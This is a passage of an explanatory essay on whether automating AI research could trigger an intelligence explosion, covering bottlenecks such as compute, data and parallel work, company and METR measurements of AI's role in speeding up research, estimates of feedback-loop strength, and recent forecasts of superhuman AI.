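Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but how much this helps depends on the same disputed point about scale. If researchers can test their ideas on a model of fixed ability, every gain in efficiency lets them run more tests. If they have to test near the frontier, the same gain also lets the company train a more advanced model, and the tests then have to use more advanced models too.

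Some ideas hardly need an experiment, only a quick check that a program still gives the right answer in less time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This gain is real but small, and some gains of this kind can only be small. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, rewriting it can at most double its efficiency.

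AI could also avoid some wasted experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. If nine in ten experiments lead nowhere, perfect predictions would help as much as having ten times the compute for experiments, but no more.

Even if experiments used no compute, the company would still need compute to train each new model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this. But Gundlach and colleagues found in retraining experiments that most of the measured gains did depend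 on scale, so part of a sudden improvement in algorithms might be useless until the company had more chips.

### When the internet runs out

Language models learn mostly from text that people have already written, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Demonstrations by human experts may also run short, because people will struggle to demonstrate tasks they cannot do themselves.

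This shortage matters more if past progress came mainly from better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Some of those gains can happen only once. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicate text from web data. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite the 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models, which argues that most improvements in methods have much the same effect as adding data. If so, models can keep learning more from the text they already have.

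Developers have responded by having models generate their own training data through reinforcement learning, so the supply doesn't depend on how much people have written. The results have been uneven, even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, which involve improving a score that a computer can measure. The same models rarely succeed at complex debugging. Building good training exercises takes considerable money and effort, although AI may eventually do some of this work.

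No program can determine whether a new drug will help patients or whether a material will survive ten years outdoors. Data in these fields arrive only as fast as people or robots can run the trials. Slow trials need not stop the self-improvement loop, which depends only on what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the ones that help AI improve algorithms. If only those capabilities accelerated, there might be breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

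A narrow system might still overcome the data limit by discovering an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while it works. Either would spread progress to fields where data are scarce. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is.

### Tasks that only people can do

A single step that still needs a person can limit the whole of AI research, as in Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks. The general rule, which comes from computer engineering, is Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of S, and the steps follow one another, then

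overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025) applies this to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job gets done only about 1.65 times as fast, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. If AI does everything in a laboratory except judge the results, and judging used to take one day in every twenty, research there can go at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI becomes at the rest.

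The law is a little too strict for a laboratory, because people whose other work has disappeared can help with the judging, as they do in Tadepalli's model. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models how far AI can speed up research in any field. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

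Amdahl's law also treats f as fixed, whereas AI has been taking over more and more tasks. When f rises from 90% to 95%, the ceiling on research speed doubles from 10 to 20 times the original, and at 97.5% it doubles again to 40. The ceiling could therefore keep rising even if AI never does every task. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Its model covers hardware research as well as software, so it doesn't establish the same result for software alone. In Tadepalli's model of that case, the cost of running AI must also fall fast enough.

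The weak point is the lack of evidence about the last few tasks to be automated. Going from 95% to 97.5% automation may be much harder than going from 50% to 52.5%, and Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult and how much they would limit progress. Debugging may be one such task, since OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

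Uneven abilities could also make progress come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two processes, where AI can improve only one. Suppose each uses half of the compute. Making one of them 100 times more efficient cuts the total to 50.5% of what it was, but the next hundredfold improvement saves less than half a percentage point more. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with designing a new kind of network.

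### Work that has to wait

Some steps take time even if no person is involved. The longest is probably the training run. A company that trains one model after another in three-month runs can finish at most four a year, however many researchers it has. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum time like this rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows extremely fast growth.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten the wait. Developers can keep improving the same model with further training and better tools instead of starting again, or they can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability in a shorter run. If a method is twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

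Research also involves waiting between steps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they know what to try next. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology.

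In the growth equation from Jones's 1995 model, extra researchers always help. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 10,000 times larger makes progress 100 times faster, and a workforce a million times larger makes it 1,000 times faster. Trammell finds this implausible. In his model, today's tools allow only so many researchers to work usefully at the same time, and any more are wasted until the tools improve. Once AI does all the research, there are three possibilities:

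- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds and the loop explodes when r is above 1.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating.

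An r below 1 still means the loop fades, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion. The historical estimates of r come from a period when, in Trammell's view, research was usually limited by the number of researchers rather than by how well their work could be divided up. They are therefore little evidence of what would happen if the workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold.

AI experiments take time partly because they consist of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values. With today's storage technology, a device holding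 all of them would be so big that light could not have crossed it since the universe began.

The other part is coordination, because a million AI researchers need different plans and have to learn from one another's results. This should be easier for them than for people, since copies of a model can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

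Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. The AIs doing the research may also become more capable over time, and the model sets no limit on progress from that source. The limit on parallel work is mainly a reason to distrust the predicted dates. Trammell proposes measuring this limit by giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

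### Better chips, more chips and more money

If a shortage of compute slows software progress, AI could help supply more. In the formula for research output, doubling both researchers and compute doubles the output, whatever the value of σ. AI already helps design chips, and Chan and colleagues add that it could automate part of chip production by speeding up robotics.

Chip production seems the feedback loop most likely to sustain acceleration, but it would also take the longest to have an effect. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last, and chip production is also the slowest of the three loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These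 odds are judgements, but the higher figure for chip technology than for software fits the history of chips, in which each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of density.

If AI research cannot grow faster than the computing capacity it uses, steady growth in chips produces steady growth in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. For progress to keep speeding up, AI would also have to make that growth rate keep rising.

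Money could create a further loop. More capable AI earns more, and the earnings pay for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the algorithm loop, and that acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. If the algorithm loop had a strength of 0.7, acceleration would fade with that loop alone, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1 and keep it going.

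Davidson and colleagues simulated such a combination, based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reached a mathematical singularity within six years. The simulation is simple and its infinite result is not a forecast, but it shows that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal when the sectors strengthen one another.

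So far, the economic loop is easier to see inside AI companies than outside them. According to data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, these companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. An economy growing this slowly cannot pay for compute that multiplies every year. If spending on AI began at 1% of national income and tripled annually, it would exceed all of national income in a little over four years.

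Electricity and public opposition could become limits even sooner. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. Anything that delayed the release of new models would also reduce the revenue available to buy the next round of chips.

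## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on AI's role in their own research, and in November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. The figures include counts of code, counts of tasks, and staff reports of how productive they feel. The most direct evidence of a speed-up is how fast a company's models improve, but this is hard to observe from outside.

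### Why a share of the code isn't a speed-up

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage early in 2025.

Two laboratories could report that same 80% even if only one of them produces more code than before. Suppose both used to write 100 lines of code a day by hand. Laboratory A still produces 100 lines, 20 from people and 80 from AI. Laboratory B now produces 500, still with 100 from people, but with another 400 from AI.

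Producing more code may not speed up research by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude's help was of this kind. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody had planned to spend that long on them. For such reasons, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

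Writing code is also only part of research, so Amdahl's law limits the gain. If coding took up 30% of a researcher's time and AI removed 80% of that time, a project would go only about 1.3 times as fast. More code can also create new work. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet in October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, had called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find,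 AI's help may have kept progress from slowing.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute. To measure the first, Anthropic grades whole research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

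The share of work at AL4 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that AI may be a poor judge of work that AI has done. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But AI helps with most of the rest too, and the grades don't show how much time that saves.

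OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher, counting only those who ran experiments, had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. AI may be part of the reason, but the company's compute also grew significantly over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Several teams used to hold office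 hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is harder to explain by growth in compute.

People still make the large decisions. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to lag behind the figures it published.

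### What agents can do without help

METR's time horizon has been growing faster. It used to double about every seven months, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. In its November update, METR put it at 3.6 months, which implies growth of about tenfold a year.

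Agents do much worse on the work researchers actually give them than on METR's test tasks. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam compared METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, with OpenAI's data on real research tasks. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. In OpenAI's data, agents working without help had an 80% success rate at a task length of only about 15 minutes, and they completed only 86% of tasks shorter than that.

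Naam concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on a half-finished project and on preferences nobody has written down. OpenAI also counts any intervention as a lack of independence, though a researcher may step in to save a few minutes when the agent would have succeeded alone. Still, a gap this wide is good evidence that the METR trend overstates how long AI can do research unaided. It doesn't show that the trend in real research is flat, and OpenAI found success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July.

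The strongest results come from problems with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic would get smaller speed-ups on a real training run, but the results show that the models have overtaken people at this kind of work.

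Results on open-ended problems are more mixed. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

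Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, describe an automated system that produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshop standards can be somewhat lower than the main conference's.

Choosing what to try next may be the ability that matters most for full automation. Anthropic tested this ability using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

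Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for acceleration. It is weaker than it looks, because the test used only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign that the models' judgement was improving, but they had not caught up with good researchers.

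### Has progress itself become faster?

If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October.

Both changes came before Claude Code. Epoch AI points out that they roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a shift towards reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Showing that AI caused a speed-up requires ruling out such explanations, which usually takes access to a company's internal data.

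METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to measure this speedup. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's data on training and compute, looked at results from its unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR then compared the recent rise in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index with the rise before October 2025.

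The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had been climbing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

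METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it regards that number as very uncertain. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers, and little by working independently. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's documents had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and later at 1.7. Including the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. The result surprised people at METR, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

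The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

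Even so, this is much better evidence than the share of code written by AI, because METR measured the output of the whole research process. It also gives us less reason to treat Google DeepMind's steady index as typical of the field. The two companies may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things.

Doubling the pace of progress is a large change, but it isn't yet an intelligence explosion in the sense of making years of progress in months. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of them several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

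### How productive do the researchers feel?

Staff estimates are far higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. In informal polls in October, staff with access to the newest internal model estimated that they produced around 12 times as much.

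Infobae reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR had made a similar complaint about an earlier survey in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

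If a company's researchers all worked four times as fast, its overall progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments would take as long as before and its compute would grow no faster. Estimates of how much faster people would have to work to double the overall pace of progress vary widely. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic once estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. The post's author guesses that speeding up everyone's work fivefold would be enough, and thinks that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold.

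METR's result supports the lower numbers. If AI had doubled or nearly doubled Anthropic's progress when even the staff's estimates had reached only 12-fold, the 40-fold requirement was much too high.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the self-improvement loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = returns to research × research gained per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms

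Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the returns to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the effect of better algorithms they use 6.5, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. That leaves the middle quantity:

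1 × g × 6.5 > 1, so g > 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, one more point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To find the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. They take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over those points. In continuous growth rates, that gives

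ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% a point. The loop strength is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to become 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. Research also needs compute, so a gain in people's output raises total research by less. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, and the gain has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's October polls would put the latest gains near the threshold. The 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported a few months before, with Claude Mythos 5. If the newest model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, a true doubling would mean a gain of more than 15% per point. The polls are too weak to show that the threshold has passed, but they are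 a reason to measure the gain properly.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would put the returns to research at about 2.1 and the threshold at 7% a point, which the 9% already exceeds. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows ninefold a year, the returns fall to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 31%.

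Chan and colleagues accept that gains in productivity have not yet reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam's scale is the same, that means a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56. Keeping the other numbers in the calibration fixed, we can work out how much AI would have to have raised research productivity over the 16 points to give each result:

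| Gain in research productivity | Gain per point | Loop strength | Times stronger it must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2.4-fold | 5.5% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 |

So Naam's range would be right if AI had made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is close to the low end of the 1.4 to 2 times gains that technical workers reported in another survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and far below what Anthropic's staff reported.

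Another method in the same paper doesn't depend on surveys and can also produce Naam's range. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation suggests that one extra capability point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the share is a tenth, one point adds 1.5% to 3%, and the loop strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No public data exist on the actual share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising fast. A loop that was 5 to 10 times too weak at the start of 2026 could have become considerably stronger by the end of the year.

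METR's assessment can be used to check both estimates. Suppose progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI caused 80% of the increase, and half of the original progress came from software, close to Tadepalli's 46% for the time horizon. AI would then have added 0.72 times the original pace. Compute was not growing any faster, so AI's entire contribution came through software, which must have been improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would have without the added help. According to the table, the loop would have to become about 2.8 times stronger.

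The same steps give about 6 for the bottom of METR's range and 1.7 for the top. This range includes both the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues and the more optimistic end of Naam's. The check is crude because it assumes that software improves in proportion to research productivity, and it spreads the gain over 16 points although Anthropic's newest models score higher than Opus 4.8. But it suggests that much of the disagreement falls within the margin of error of the best measurement we have. On either estimate, AI could already be speeding up research even if the loop can't yet sustain the acceleration.

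### Data that companies could publish

Companies have most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask first for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories. Outsiders have little data on training compute since 2024, so they can't tell how much of a new model's ability came from better methods and how much from a larger training run. If companies published the compute used for each new model, outsiders could tell whether efficiency growth is closer to threefold or tenfold, and therefore whether the threshold is closer to 15% or 7%.

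To measure how fast research effort is growing, economists also need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI for research. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic's published figures, safety work received about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of July 2026. That figure helps people judge Anthropic's priorities, but it doesn't give economists the breakdown they need. Staff figures would also be more useful if companies listed researchers, engineers and other employees separately.

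The effect of better AI on research is the hardest quantity to measure, and the best way to measure it would be a randomised trial. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams for a month, leave the other half with the old one, and compare what they achieved. Existing surveys ask people to imagine working without AI, but the feedback loop between AI and AI research depends on how much each further improvement in capability adds. Companies could also report what share of their technical advances AI produced, and how people, AI and mixed teams compare on real training problems when given the same budget.

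Some of this is commercially sensitive. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that a detailed account of the speed-up would help others go faster. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standardised reports, which companies could give to regulators and outside auditors. Current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside the companies or don't specify which figures to report. Spending shares and the results of a trial would also reveal much less about a company's methods than the evidence Anthropic withheld.

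## How soon could it happen?

Predicted dates for the singularity differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events. AI that can do all AI research, AI that matches people at everything, and an intelligence explosion could arrive years apart, and the first could arrive without the others following.

### Dates that have come and gone

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they didn't come close.

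In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The first prediction failed, since GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had a time horizon of four minutes. The second could still prove correct, since 2030 is four years away.

In 2001, Kurzweil expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. This was too early. The best gaming graphics card of 2023 cost more than $1,000 and performed less than a hundredth as many calculations a second at standard precision. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in that one year to be a billion times as powerful as all human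 intelligence in 2005. Several forecasters now expect human-level AI before 2029.

More recent forecasts have moved in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. By the end of that year the group had a new model that put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's own estimates had been later than 2027 even when it was published. In response to the change, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that national policy had been built on a fantasy.

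Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" (the date by which he thinks one is as likely as not to exist) went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. That is a much smaller achievement than superintelligence, so we can't compare mid-2028 directly with 2034.

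### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would come close to fully automating AI research. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

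The change was mainly due to METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress there is about twice as fast as before and AI caused about 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive they had used. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Marcus had declared postponed.

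They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
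| Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The method in the second row assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate until it matches a superhuman researcher's. The two dates in that row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. In the third row, Lifland and colleagues get December if they accept what Anthropic's staff say about their productivity, and July if they assume that all the speed-up happened in the past year.

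The February date comes from a different procedure. The group's model has many uncertain inputs, so it produces many possible histories of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up research by about 1.7 times in November 2026, then looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in them. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically right. But the remaining histories were very unlikely under the model, and in a typical one AI already matched the research taste of a median human researcher in September. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that current models could not design useful tests of AI. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusions.

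Most of the rows rely on about a year of data from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. That is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, and it would hardly justify bringing the dates forward.

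### What others expect

Several others shortened their forecasts in the same few weeks. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

Two founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The two forecasts may be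 closer than their dates suggest, since a minimal AGI could arrive well before one that meets Hassabis's higher standard.

AI companies have also named dates. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. A researcher at Redwood Research argued in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the prediction was unlikely to come true, but gave the company credit for making one at all. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. Companies have reasons to announce targets besides thinking they are likely to meet them.

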